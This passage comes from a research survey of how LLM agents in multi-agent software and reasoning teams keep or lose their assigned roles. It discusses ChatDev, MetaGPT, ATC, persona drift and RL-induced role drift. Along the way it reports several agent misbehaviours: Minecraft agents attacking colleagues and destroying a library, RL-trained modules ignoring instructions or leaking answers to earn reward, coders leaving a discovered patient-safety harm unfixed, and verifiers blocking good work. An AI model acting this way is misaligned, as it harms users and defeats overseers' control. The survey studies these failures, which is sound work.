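Differences this small could be luck. Since every version received the same 32 requests, a fair test looks only at requests where two versions had different results. In the most favourable case, the new prompts rescued three programs and spoiled none. If the two versions were really equally good, the probability of such a one-sided result, in either direction, would be

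2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25

If the new workflow fixed five programs and broke none, the probability would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06. Any broken programs would raise these probabilities, so neither repair can reach the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Cemri and colleagues don't report repeated runs of ChatDev, and they say the improvements are not substantial.

Even a large gain wouldn't show that keeping to roles had helped, because the new prompts changed several things at once. The tester's prompt now includes the lines "Check the edge cases and special cases" and "Do not miss any cases." A tester that follows them may find more bugs whether or not the product officer oversteps its authority. The reviewer's prompt no longer lists fixing bugs among its abilities, and several employees' prompts now state whom they report to. To isolate the effect of authority, researchers would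 have to change only the rule about ending conversations, then count how often the product officer still broke it.

It is also unclear how firmly that rule held. Cemri and colleagues call the repair a workflow adjustment in one place and a change to the role prompts in another. The published prompt gives the chief executive "the authority to make final decisions and terminate conversations when appropriate", but that text alone can't stop the product officer from sending the end marker.

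### The same kind of repair in AG2

Cemri and colleagues tested AG2 more thoroughly, with 200 mathematics problems and six repetitions. In the original version, a student agent worked with an assistant that could run Python code. One fix gave the agents a clearer prompt with a section for checking the answer. Another replaced the pair with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation.

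| AG2 version | Accuracy with GPT-4 | Accuracy with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| New prompt | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| Three specialists | 85.50% | 88.83% |

The new prompt gained about five percentage points with either model, or roughly ten problems out of 200. The three specialists did almost as well with GPT-4o, but their small gain with GPT-4 was not statistically significant (Wilcoxon test, p = 0.4).

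With GPT-4o, the gain from each repair had p = 0.03. If the test paired the six repetitions, this is the lowest possible p-value, 2 × (1/2)⁶, and each repair must have improved the result in every repetition. Random variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain the gains, though a different set of problems might give a different result.

The new prompt did at least as well as the specialists without dividing the work any further, so this experiment gives little reason to credit the roles. It does show that the same redesign can help one model and do almost nothing for another.

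### Two companies on the same model

A comparison of ChatDev and MetaGPT provides the clearest evidence that design matters. Both ran GPT-4o on the same 100 programming tasks. MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in system design and coordination between agents, but 1.56 times as many in checking the work. Cemri and colleagues suggest that MetaGPT's operating procedures keep agents to their specifications, while ChatDev's separate review and testing phases catch more mistakes.

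These differences can't come from the model, since both companies used the same one. But role disobedience is only one of the 11 failure types in the first two categories, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from agents keeping their roles. MetaGPT's agents also exchange documents instead of chatting, which gives them fewer chances to restart a conversation or go off topic.

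### The same role on different models

Changing the model inside one company also changes how many failures occur. In MetaGPT, GPT-4o had 39% fewer system design failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet was newer. A later model therefore doesn't always follow its role or task better.

In a rough comparison of the Qwen and CodeLlama counts, replacing CodeLlama with Qwen in ChatDev reduced role disobedience more than moving CodeLlama to MetaGPT did. With Qwen, the choice of company made little difference to it. This supports the view that a strict design mainly compensates for a model that can't follow its role prompt, at least for this type of failure.

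*RoleFUZZER* (2026) tests models in roles such as tutor and financial advisor under varied user behaviour. As a tutor, Qwen3-32B broke the rule on academic integrity in 88.9% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 58.6% and Gemma-4-31B in 45.5%. Claude broke the rule about the tutor's teaching role in 32.5% of cases, Qwen in 27.9% and Gemma in 2.5%. A model that reliably follows one rule of a role may therefore often break another.

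#### Senior agents that count votes

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight recent models did the work of a senior role. In one scenario, an area chair agent at a scientific conference reads a paper and its reviews and makes a recommendation, then a program chair agent makes the final decision. Both are supposed to weigh the reviewers' arguments. Both received three vague reviews that opposed the paper's real outcome and one specific review that supported it.

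The program chair, given only a job title and a task, followed the vague majority in 20% of decisions when it ran on Claude Opus 5 and 71% when it ran on GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3-Flash did better than GLM-5.3, at 43%, and the three versions of GPT-5.6 ranged from 47% to 51%. The choice of model mattered, but stronger models didn't always fail less often.

Following the majority isn't always wrong, since a chair might reach the same decision from the paper alone. Xie and colleagues found that seeing the reviews raised the rate at which chairs agreed with the majority by 17 percentage points on average. The rate didn't increase for Claude Opus 5 and rose by 47 points for GLM-5.3.

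A prompt that spelled out the chair's duties reduced majority following from 48% to 28% across the eight models. Agreement with a majority that had argued its case well also fell, from 99% to 91%, so the prompt may have made the chairs more reluctant to agree with anyone, as well as more careful.

The program chair, the second level of management, added little. Under the basic prompt, it agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 decisions in this test. It still agreed in 891 of 939 when instructed to override recommendations based only on vote counts.

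### Failures that obedience won't fix

A company can also fail while every agent obeys its own rules. *EAIR* (2026) reports a simulation of business teams in which, in 47 of 60 episodes, agents made payments within their individual approval limits that together exceeded the organization's cap. Better instruction following wouldn't prevent this if the instructions cover only individual limits, but a program that adds up the payments before approving another could.

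Some roles also conflict with what a model learned in training. *When Roles Fail* (2026) studies agents that have to interpret political statements charitably or critically. It finds that a single contradicting fact can make the charitable agent abandon its role. A more capable model might notice such facts more often and so break this role more often. The equivalent in a software company would be an agent assigned to defend a design it can see is faulty.

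### Coordination as a separate layer

If the rules between agents cause failures of their own, builders may want to specify them separately from the agents. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov propose a coordination layer that defines who the agents are, who may message whom, who decides what, and when each agent acts. It also defines how the system combines their answers, when the work ends, and what happens after an error. Such a layer would cover who can end a discussion, which ChatDev's original rules did not fully specify.

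Nechepurenko and Shuvalov hoped to predict from this specification alone how a team would fail. By their count, three of five predictions held in their forecasting experiment. They expected a team with a manager agent to give well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events it rated 70% likely would happen about 70% of the time, but its calibration was the second worst of the five teams.

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) rejects fixed roles and argues that they copy human limitations that models don't have. But agents with almost complete freedom had a quality score of 0.503, while agents working in sequence scored 0.724 in a pilot test. Rules about the order of work can therefore help even when nobody assigns roles.

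*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses limits that weaken as agents delegate work. For example, permission to inspect a file can turn into permission to edit it if the next agent reads a summary that omits the restriction. The paper proposes storing each limit in a signed record outside the conversation. Before an important action, a program checks that the record is current and that it permits this agent to take that action on that file. A cleanup agent allowed to delete only temporary files then can't delete a failing test, however good its explanation. But the check works only if the program can tell what an action will do, which is harder for a message than for a command to delete a file.

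### How ATC scores and rewrites messages

Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, check the messages themselves. Their method, Agent Trajectory Control, treats each role as a contract and intervenes before a message reaches the agent's colleagues. A separate program, called an encoder, first converts the message and its context into a list of numbers, z, which represents what the message does. Role descriptions and example messages define the directions in this numerical space that belong to each role. ATC then calculates a drift score:

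E = D_out + D_leak + 0.5 D_ling + 0.75 D_logic

In a pilot, a fixed rubric separated messages that stayed in role from those that had drifted. The table gives the average of each part of the score.

| Part of the score | What it measures | In role | Drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| D_out | Behaviour outside the agent's own role | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| D_leak | Behaviour that belongs to other roles | 0.11 | 0.49 |
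| D_ling | Kinds of statement the role may not make, such as delegating | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| D_logic | Forbidden acts present, or required acts missing | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| **E** | **Weighted total** | **0.36** | **1.47** |

The first two parts had a correlation of 0.76, so agents that left their own role tended to move towards a colleague's. Some of this correlation may be automatic, because the more of a message that falls outside the agent's own role, the more there is that can fall within a colleague's.

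To correct a message, ATC looks for a nearby point z′ within the agent's own role that has little overlap with other roles. It minimizes

‖z′ − z‖² + 0.5‖Qz′‖²

where Qz′ is the part of z′ that other roles share. The first term keeps the new message close to the original, and the second discourages the overlap. A language model then rewrites the message to fit this target. In one example, an agent that carries out tasks wrote, "I will update the shared memory to mark this request as approved." In the rewritten version, it waits for one colleague to update the memory and another to confirm the approval. ATC scores the new message too, but the published algorithm releases it whatever the score.

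#### What the tests of ATC found

Maliha and colleagues tested ATC on business workflows, general collaboration and real software bugs. One team had ten agents that all used the same model. The table compares three ways of managing this team, including a fixed workflow in the style of MetaGPT. An automatic judge decided whether each message was in role.

| Method | Business tasks completed | Messages in role | Software bugs fixed | Messages in role |
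|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompts only | 61.3% | 72.6% | 31.8% | 68.7% |
| Fixed workflow | 68.1% | 82.6% | 36.9% | 78.6% |
| ATC | 74.6% | 91.8% | 42.3% | 88.7% |

With role prompts alone, ten agents from several model families were slightly worse at keeping their roles on business tasks, at 69.7%. ATC raised this to 92.7%. In a harder test with 12 agents, the experimenters asked one agent to do another's job. The team completed 42.5% of its tasks with role prompts alone, 57.9% with the fixed workflow and 70.8% with ATC.

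These results suggest that builders can reduce role violations without changing the model. Some of the improvement in completed tasks may come from revision alone, because ATC gives every message a second draft and none of the comparison methods rewrote messages without using the role score. It is also unclear why the average number of model calls in the 12-agent team rose only from 12.4 to 15.2, since rewriting every message should roughly double it.

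The tests provide little evidence about whether the strongest models need such a controller. A single agent with the same total context budget fixed only 27.4% of the software bugs, so the underlying model was probably much weaker than the best models of 2026.

Strict enforcement can also remove useful work, because real jobs overlap. Maliha and colleagues examined 100 messages in which an agent had a legitimate reason to do something that another role also does. ATC's correction was harmful in 5.6% of cases, and in 18.4% when they quadrupled the penalty for overlap.

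### When the reviewer obeys and the team loses

Yang and colleagues enforced roles through message format. Their teams solved competition mathematics problems using a planner, an executor and a reviewer, all running on the same model. The planner's format had no field for a final answer, so the planner couldn't submit one.

Enforcing the roles stopped the planner from answering but not from doing the executor's calculations. A judge found no real division of labour in 7% to 19% of the first rounds it examined. Between 8% and 17% of runs never finished because agents kept producing messages in the wrong format. The weakest model did this most often, so even a rigid design depends on the model's ability to work within it. Compared with ordinary role prompts, enforcement changed final accuracy by −2.25, −0.5 and +1.75 percentage points on the three models, and only the first change was statistically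 significant.

The reviewer also decided when to submit an answer to an evaluator, and this power mattered more. The evaluator knew the correct solution and returned a hint after a wrong answer. Reviewers with ordinary role prompts often withheld approval, so their teams received few hints. With the model gemma-4, Yang and colleagues kept the role prompts but submitted an answer in every round, whatever the reviewer decided. The share of initially wrong answers that the team later corrected rose from 19.8% to 61.3%.

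The reviewer mostly stayed in its role. It followed its prompt by being critical, but the design let it block information that the team needed. The same could happen in ChatDev if a superior with final authority kept rejecting code when a quick test would have shown how to fix it.

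## Is ignoring a colleague a sign of loyalty to one's own department?

In a human firm, a programmer who ignores a tester's bug report may be protecting the programmers. Accepting the report means admitting a mistake, doing extra work and perhaps taking the blame for a delay. A copy of a language model can also ignore a report, but it lacks most of these motives. It has no bonus or career, and ChatDev's programmer agent starts each phase without a record of earlier arguments. If it favours programmers, the preference must come from its role prompt or from the conversation so far.

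*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists mixed motives as a risk even when one organisation controls every agent, because agents that each pursue a sensible objective can produce a bad result together. The paper treats this as a separate problem from failed communication and conformity.

A programmer agent loyal to its department would ignore messages selectively, disregarding reports of problems in its code but acting on messages that suit it. The failure taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues can't show whether agents do this, because its label for ignored input records only that an agent disregarded a message. The label probably applies to a few percent of runs with the stronger models. Several other explanations fit the same traces, and most have better evidence than loyalty does.

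### Messages that never arrived

An agent can't ignore information it never received. Liu and colleagues had four experts look for causes of failure in 360 software projects, which were built with six models and six development methods. ChatDev and prompting the model directly had the most serious problems with missing features, and in both, whoever wrote the code had no direct access to an analysis of the requirements.

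ChatDev has an agent that analyses requirements, but its programmer receives only general guidance from the executive officer. Someone who looked only at the finished program might conclude that the programmer had ignored the analyst, when the executive had not passed the analysis on.

Liu and colleagues also credit ChatDev with repeating the original requirements and earlier messages in its prompts. The most likely explanation that fits both this and their other finding is that the programmer saw some form of the customer's request but not a colleague's detailed analysis of it. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by giving ChatDev's programmer the analysis and counting the missing features again.

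An agent can also lose information before sending it to a colleague. MetaGPT's product manager repeatedly rewrote or shortened the requirements, although it was told to restate them. An engineer that leaves out a feature because it was missing from those requirements hasn't ignored a colleague.

MetaGPT's engineer sometimes ignored the architect's file structure, a document it should have had, which looks much like one department ignoring another. Inconsistent code, such as missing files and syntax errors, made up 44% of MetaGPT's failures. The engineer had disregarded the file structure in more than 43% of those cases, or about 19% of all failures.

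But the engineer gained nothing by ignoring the architect, since a program with missing files reflects badly on engineering. The engineer's prompts also contained more than ten times as much material about using tools as about writing code. Liu and colleagues suggest that this imbalance caused many of the syntax errors, and it may also have made the engineer less likely to follow the architect's instructions.

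### Messages that arrived but changed nothing

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 failed debates, typically among three, five or seven agents. In most tasks, the agents first answered a question independently. They then read one another's answers and reasons and could change their own answers, for up to five rounds in total. A language model labelled the failures, and one debate could have several labels. The table shows the labels most relevant to ignored input.

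| What went wrong | Debates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Group kept a mistaken framing after a correction | 1,993 | 62.1% |
| Agents agreed too early | 1,913 | 59.6% |
| Agents ignored a correction or gave it too little weight | 697 | 21.7% |
| Agents failed to use a helpful correction, test result or warning | 494 | 15.4% |
| Agents ignored evidence or a tool's result, or didn't share it | 300 | 9.3% |
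| Agents understood the question or its terms differently | 98 | 3.1% |
| An agent didn't clearly pass on what it knew | 29 | 0.9% |
| Agents misread evidence or a tool's output | 14 | 0.4% |
| Agents refused to revise their positions | 5 | 0.2% |

The 697 debates in the third row are a subset of the 1,993 in the first. Agents often ignored useful corrections but seldom misread evidence. Refusal to revise, which most resembles a department defending its position, occurred in only five debates. The true number may be higher, because the labelling model could have labelled some refusals as ignored corrections.

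The order of events is also evidence against loyalty. After a group had agreed too early, its agents ignored a correction in 16.5% of cases, 1.62 times the rate in comparable debates without early agreement. These agents were going along with their colleagues, whereas an agent loyal to its department would hold out against them.

Pitre and colleagues also ran the same questions with and without assigned roles, such as skeptic, verifier and evidence reader. Roles had no detectable effect on how often agents ignored corrections. If roles created loyalties, agents with roles should have ignored corrections more often. Letting agents retrieve documents had a much larger effect, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

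This is the most direct evidence against the loyalty explanation, but it comes from debates about questions, where agents have no departmental work to protect. The comparison of ignored corrections left out the programming tasks because the researchers couldn't reliably match the labels for those tasks to the original debates. Many of the teams also mixed different models, so their agents weren't all copies of one model.

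### Problems that are nobody's job

People are less likely to deal with a problem when others could, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in teams of nine copies of one model. A project manager divided a programming job into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders. The agents shared a goal, and their roles did not conflict.

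One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even a perfect selection would cost an average of

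(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

No program could meet both demands, so the agents had to decide how much to favour safety over savings. In a second job, a news recommender, a limit on misinformation conflicted with a target for views. The table shows how many percentage points higher a single agent scored on safety than the team did.

| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
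| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 16.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 14.6 |

The single agent always did better, but the size of the gap depended on both the model and the job. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one job and the smallest on the other, so a more capable model doesn't reliably remove the problem.

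To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, seen that the program missed sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Although each team had nine agents that could have done these things, teams running Mythos Preview tested less often than a single agent, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to attempt a repair when they did discover it. Some agents that saw the harm wrote that a colleague should fix it. Others argued that it didn't need fixing, or finished their work without mentioning it.

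Across the five models, the single agent's sepsis program caught 24.1 percentage points more cases than the team's. Controlling for testing, discovery and attempted repairs reduced the gap to 3.9 points, so these behaviours explained about 84% of it. Attempted repairs alone explained more than half of the original gap. On the news recommender, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, and that result wasn't statistically significant. The experimenters set how each team was organised but not whether its agents tested or repaired anything, so even the sepsis result doesn't prove that these behaviours caused the gap.

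Naming a safety lead helped the sepsis team more than any other single change. The manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed it to edit any file. With this change, the team's share of cases caught was 26.4 points higher than the basic team's, slightly more than the single agent's advantage over the basic team. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help, and neither did having the coders review one another's work. On the news recommender, a safety lead alone gained only 1.5 points, but a lead and a written safety specification together gained 8.5.

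The coders' neglect came from keeping to their roles. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task can be sensible, since an agent that takes initiative outside it can also do harm. A loyal coder would defend its module against criticism, but these coders mostly left alone a fault that belonged to no particular module. The safety lead was another copy of the same model, and a different assignment was enough to make it look after the whole program. Its success doesn't show that the other coders listened, because it could edit their files itself.

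The basic team had no direct messaging, so its coders were ignoring problems they had seen themselves, not warnings from a colleague. Diffusion of responsibility could still explain some ignored messages in a software company. For example, if a tester reports that saved games disappear when two modules run together, each module's programmer may leave the report for the other to handle.

### A role's goal that crowds out the shared goal

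*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes an explanation closer to loyalty. The paper divides a task into temporary subgoals, such as finding evidence or checking an answer, and calls it goal drift when a subgoal displaces the overall goal.

Shen and colleagues' question-answering team had a planner, two searchers, a verifier and a summarizer, all running on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In their example, the searchers delivered answers that already met the goal, but the verifier kept rejecting them, so the team had to revise them repeatedly. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the verifier giving too much weight to its own aim of accepting only answers that are beyond doubt. The reviewers that withheld approval in Yang and colleagues' mathematics teams behaved similarly.

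An agent with no colleagues can also drift, so such a verifier may not be defending its department, though it might look that way to a searcher. In another example, a single agent found the actress it needed in its first search, then ran three more searches on the same film, continuing with a subgoal it had already achieved.

Shen and colleagues don't count how often verifiers reject good answers, but they did add a supervising agent that saw the overall task and each piece of work as it passed between agents. It could attach advice or send the work back. The team was scored on how many words its answers shared with the correct ones. A trained supervisor that could step in at every handoff raised the average score from 42.49 to 47.83. An untrained supervisor with the same freedom lowered it to 35.34, perhaps because it was itself a poor judge of when to interfere.

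The supervisor used a stronger model than the team and could correct any kind of mistake, so the gain doesn't show that excessive attention to role goals caused the original failures. The verifier may also have rejected good answers because it couldn't recognise them, which would be incompetence rather than a conflict between goals.

Even if the explanation is right, the behavior is not loyalty in the human sense. A verifier that rejects too much because its prompt tells it to verify is following its instructions too narrowly. A loyal verifier would side with verifiers as a group, or keep defending their standards after its instructions changed.

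### Agents that give way too easily

Chen and colleagues describe agents in AgentVerse that were easy to talk out of a position, which would be unexpected if copies formed strong loyalties to their roles. In one example of what they call conformity, three Minecraft agents had to gather leather, but one of them, Charlie, started making unrelated items. The other two, Alice and Bob, criticised this in the next discussion, and Charlie admitted the mistake and returned to the common task.

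The agents also helped one another without being asked. In one case, Alice and Bob finished their own assignments and then offered to help Charlie, who was still short of leather. A worker who cared only about its own assignment would have had no reason to offer.

Deferring to a colleague can also do harm. Agents on GPT-3.5 dropped correct answers to mathematics problems after mistaken criticism. Chen and colleagues didn't see this in agents on GPT-4, so stronger models may be better at resisting bad advice. An agent that resists advice only because the advice is wrong can look disloyal to its team or loyal to its role.

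Instead of gathering raw materials, some of the Minecraft agents occasionally attacked other agents or destroyed a village library to get what they needed. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a search for efficiency. The acts served the shared task of making items such as books and bookshelves. They can't have served a particular role, because every agent was given the same description, that of an experienced player. Attacking a colleague might still have advanced an agent's own assignment while harming the group, which would resemble goal drift.

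These Minecraft cases are individual examples, with no count of how often each kind of behaviour occurred. They show that agents can put a shared task above their own plans, but these agents had identical roles, so they had no departments to choose between. Charlie's case would be stronger evidence if Charlie had been a programmer who gave up one of the programmers' priorities at a tester's request.

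### How to test for loyalty

A test for departmental loyalty would have to show that agents mostly ignore messages that conflict with their own role's goal, and that this bias moves with the role prompt when two agents swap roles.

For the first part, researchers could send a programmer agent three kinds of true and useful message. The first would conflict with its role's goal, such as a report that a finished function needs rewriting. The second would concern its work without conflicting with that goal, such as a request to add a function the design calls for. The third would describe a problem outside any single role, such as the saved games that disappear when two modules run together. All three should require about the same amount of work. Otherwise, an agent that ignores messages to avoid effort would look loyal.

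The researchers would also have to check that each message was in the agent's context, and leave out any that the agent rejected for a good reason. The bias is then

B = P(ignored | conflicts with the role's goal) − P(ignored | concerns the role's work, no conflict)

where P is the share of messages of each kind that the agent ignored. If messages simply get lost in a long context, B should be close to zero. Diffusion of responsibility would mainly raise the share ignored among the third kind, which isn't part of B. Loyalty and a dominant subgoal would both make B positive, so this part of the test can't separate them.

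The swap test can show whether an agent's bias toward its own department follows its role prompt, provided the programmer and tester exchange positions in the workflow as well as prompts. If the former programmer then accepts bug reports about the code but ignores complaints about the tests, the bias has followed the prompt.

If the former programmer still dismisses reports about the code, its history affects its behavior more than its new instructions do. That would look more like human loyalty, though the agent might only be defending text it wrote. Giving it reports about another programmer's code could distinguish these explanations, since a loyal agent would dismiss those reports too.

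None of these studies tested whether agents ignore colleagues out of loyalty to their own department. Pitre and colleagues compared teams with and without roles, but they didn't swap roles or sort the ignored corrections by whether they conflicted with the recipient's goal. Srinivasan and colleagues changed who was responsible for safety, but only from the start of a run. Until a study tests this directly, an ignored bug report is weak evidence of loyalty, and a researcher who finds one should first check whether the programmer received it.

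## Does a role outlast the prompt that set it?

An agent loyal to its department would keep behaving like a member of it after its instructions changed. In most experiments with prompted roles, however, the role behaviour starts to fade while the role prompt is still in the context. Training, by contrast, changes a model's weights, so a trained model can persistently do something that its role prompt forbids.

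### How long a prompted role lasts

The newest turn-by-turn measurements come from *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, September 2026). GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, the same four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

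Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, even though the persona stayed in the system message throughout. Leins and colleagues also tested several kinds of reminder, in 200 conversations each.

| Reminder | First rating | Last rating | Slowing of the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Two general sentences, on a schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Whole persona, on a schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
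| Whole persona, when the score had shifted | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, when the score had shifted | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

For the specific corrections, another model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote instructions about which symptoms to show more or less. The last column covers the period after the second rating, when reminders could first have an effect.

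Each reminder stayed in the context for a single reply, and its effect seems to have been brief. When the student received the whole persona on a schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.82 points between ratings if there was a reminder in between, and fell by 5.19 if there wasn't. (The second figure includes the steep early decline, before the first reminder.)

A real student might also show fewer symptoms as the conversation moved on, and the study had no human comparison. Some of the decline may therefore be due to the topic rather than a loss of the role.

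Roles also fade over much longer conversations. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters for more than 100 rounds. The models gradually returned to the way they write without a persona. By the last round, 41% fewer text patterns distinguished a character's answers from ordinary ones. The roles faded less in larger models, but they faded even in the largest.

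The characters faded faster when the user asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when the user interviewed them. Job roles in software companies may last longer than these characters did, even though the agents spend nearly all their time on tasks. A programmer's role is the task itself, whereas writing a recipe gives a vampire character little chance to sound like a vampire.

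*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an earlier example of this kind of fading. In a 2024 experiment, copies of LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to each other. The newer measurements show that the fading still occurs in better models.

An agent talking to another agent can also start to imitate its partner, as CAMEL's agents did when they flipped roles. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in more than 2,500 conversations, mostly about transactions. Agents dropped their roles and mirrored their partners in up to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and subject. The problem arose as conversations grew longer, starting at about seven agent turns. Requiring structured replies at selected points reduced the rate to 9%.

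#### Long programming sessions

Two studies of programming conversations seem to disagree about whether a model drifts from its default manner as a helpful assistant. Neither study covers drift from an assigned job.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, collected 57 long sessions, most of them real software work. They copied the context at various points and used each copy to ask the model unrelated questions, such as what its favourite programming language was. A model with a fresh context usually replies that it has no preferences, but after a long session it may choose Python. They tested 23 models on one session of 9,643 steps and rated from 0 to 3 how assistant-like the answers were. For 17 of the models, the rating was at least 0.30 points lower after the session than after meaningless filler of the same length.

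This drift was already present at the first measurement and didn't grow steadily. Shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the sessions seem to have shifted the models' manner in a general way, without leaving habits specific to one copy's history. Drift in the same direction won't make two agents more different from each other.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that three open models were generally stable in coding conversations and drifted most in conversations about philosophy and therapy. This result and that of Ding and colleagues may both be right, because the paper tracks the models' activations during chats, while Ding and colleagues judged answers to off-topic questions after much longer sessions.

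### Removing the prompt in mid-conversation

Nobody seems to have published a test that removes or swaps role prompts partway through a ChatDev or MetaGPT run. The closest thing to a removal test began as an accident with a personal assistant.

In February 2026, an agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, began referring to Paul as someone else. It also claimed that it couldn't message its user on Discord, even though they were using Discord at the time. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) traced the problem to the software around the model. The software sent Paul's role prompt when a session started but left it out whenever the session resumed. The conversation history remained, so the agent still had plenty of information about Paul.

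Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault. Each session included 1 to 15 "heartbeats", automatic messages that prompt the agent to check for anything that needs attention. A person then addressed Paul by name.

| Condition | Sessions with a failure |
|---|---|
| Role prompt sent every turn | 0 of 20 |
| Role prompt sent only at the start | 37 of 40 |
| Role prompt missing, then restored for the person's message | 0 of 10 |

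The agent could fail by treating Paul as someone else, not recognizing the chat channel, or replying with the code meant for heartbeats. The missing text also included instructions about heartbeats and the channel, so some failures may have had little to do with identity. But the agent treated Paul as someone else in 31 of the 40 sessions, and a single heartbeat could cause this.

When the prompt disappeared after the agent and a person had a conversation rich in details about Paul, the agent didn't treat Paul as someone else in any of 20 sessions. This suggests that conversation history can sometimes keep an agent in its role without the prompt, at least for a turn.

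Normal behaviour doesn't always mean that an agent has kept its role, though. In another test without the role prompt, the person didn't use Paul's name, and none of ten agents showed any confusion about who they were, but all ten identified themselves as Claude when Fraile Navarro asked them directly. Some of the 20 agents that seemed to remain Paul might not have identified themselves as Paul if asked the same question.

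The equivalent test in a software company would be to delete a reviewer's prompt and see whether the agent keeps reviewing. The result could differ from Paul's for two reasons. First, a reviewer's history contains examples of reviewing, while a heartbeat gives an agent almost nothing to do in character. Second, Paul's software had its own system prompt, which remained after the persona disappeared, and the agent could fall back on its identity as Claude, so the experiment partly replaced one role with another. The experiment also used only one model.

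*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) gives some reason to expect that a reviewer would keep reviewing. It finds that a model's earlier behaviour in a conversation makes similar behaviour more likely later, most strongly when the behaviour is refusing requests. The effect disappears when the conversation is inconsistent. An agent might therefore keep reviewing if the next message looks like more of the same work, and stop if it changes the subject.

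### How training can work against a role

The experiments so far changed only the text that a model receives. *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker, July 2026) reports what happens when training changes the weights. The researchers studied systems of modules, each with one job, and trained them with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. The reward depended only on whether the system's final answer was correct.

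Both systems answered questions. In the first, one module turned a yes-or-no question into a search query, a conventional search program found Wikipedia passages, and a module called the Reader answered the question. Both trained modules started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with three billion weights. The Reader's role prompt told it to use the passages and not to rely on outside knowledge that conflicted with them.

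Cao and colleagues checked whether the Reader obeyed by altering the passages to support the opposite answer. For example, one question was whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. Both are in California, but the altered passages place Mount Diablo in Nevada, so a Reader that uses them should answer no.

Before reinforcement learning, 86% of the Reader's answers agreed with the altered passages. Training reduced this to 54%, close to the 50.6% expected from a Reader that ignores the passages. Meanwhile, the system's accuracy on the original questions rose. The search program sometimes found the wrong passage, so the Reader could earn more reward by relying on what it already knew.

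In the second system, a Decomposer split a complicated question into simpler ones, and a Solver answered them in order. The Decomposer used a model with seven billion weights, and the Solver used one with half a billion. The Decomposer had access to the supporting passages but was prompted not to write the answers into its questions.

Training raised the share of the Decomposer's questions that contained an answer from 14% to 60%. One task was to name another county that borders the one containing Imperial, Texas. The Decomposer should have asked for the first county and then referred to it as "#1". Instead, it found the name in the passages and asked which other county borders Pecos County. The Solver was too weak to answer many of the simpler questions, so supplying part of the answer was an easy way to earn more reward.

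Cao and colleagues call this role drift: a module leaves its assigned role while the score of the whole system holds or rises.

#### Role utility

Role utility measures how much a role prompt changes a model's predictions. Cao and colleagues define it as the log-probability of a word under the role prompt minus its log-probability under a neutral prompt:

u(h, v) = log p(v | h, role prompt) − log p(v | h, neutral prompt)

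Here h is the text so far, and v is a possible next word or piece of a word. The value is positive if the role prompt makes v more likely and negative if it makes v less likely.

The Decomposer's role prompt includes an example about the population of the country where Mount Everest is located. A good second question is "What is the population of #1?" and a bad one is "What is the population of Nepal?" Suppose the Decomposer has written "What is the population of" and has to choose the next word. The probabilities in this table are invented:

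| Next word | Role prompt | Neutral prompt | Role utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Nepal | 0.10 | 0.40 | log 0.25 ≈ −1.39 |

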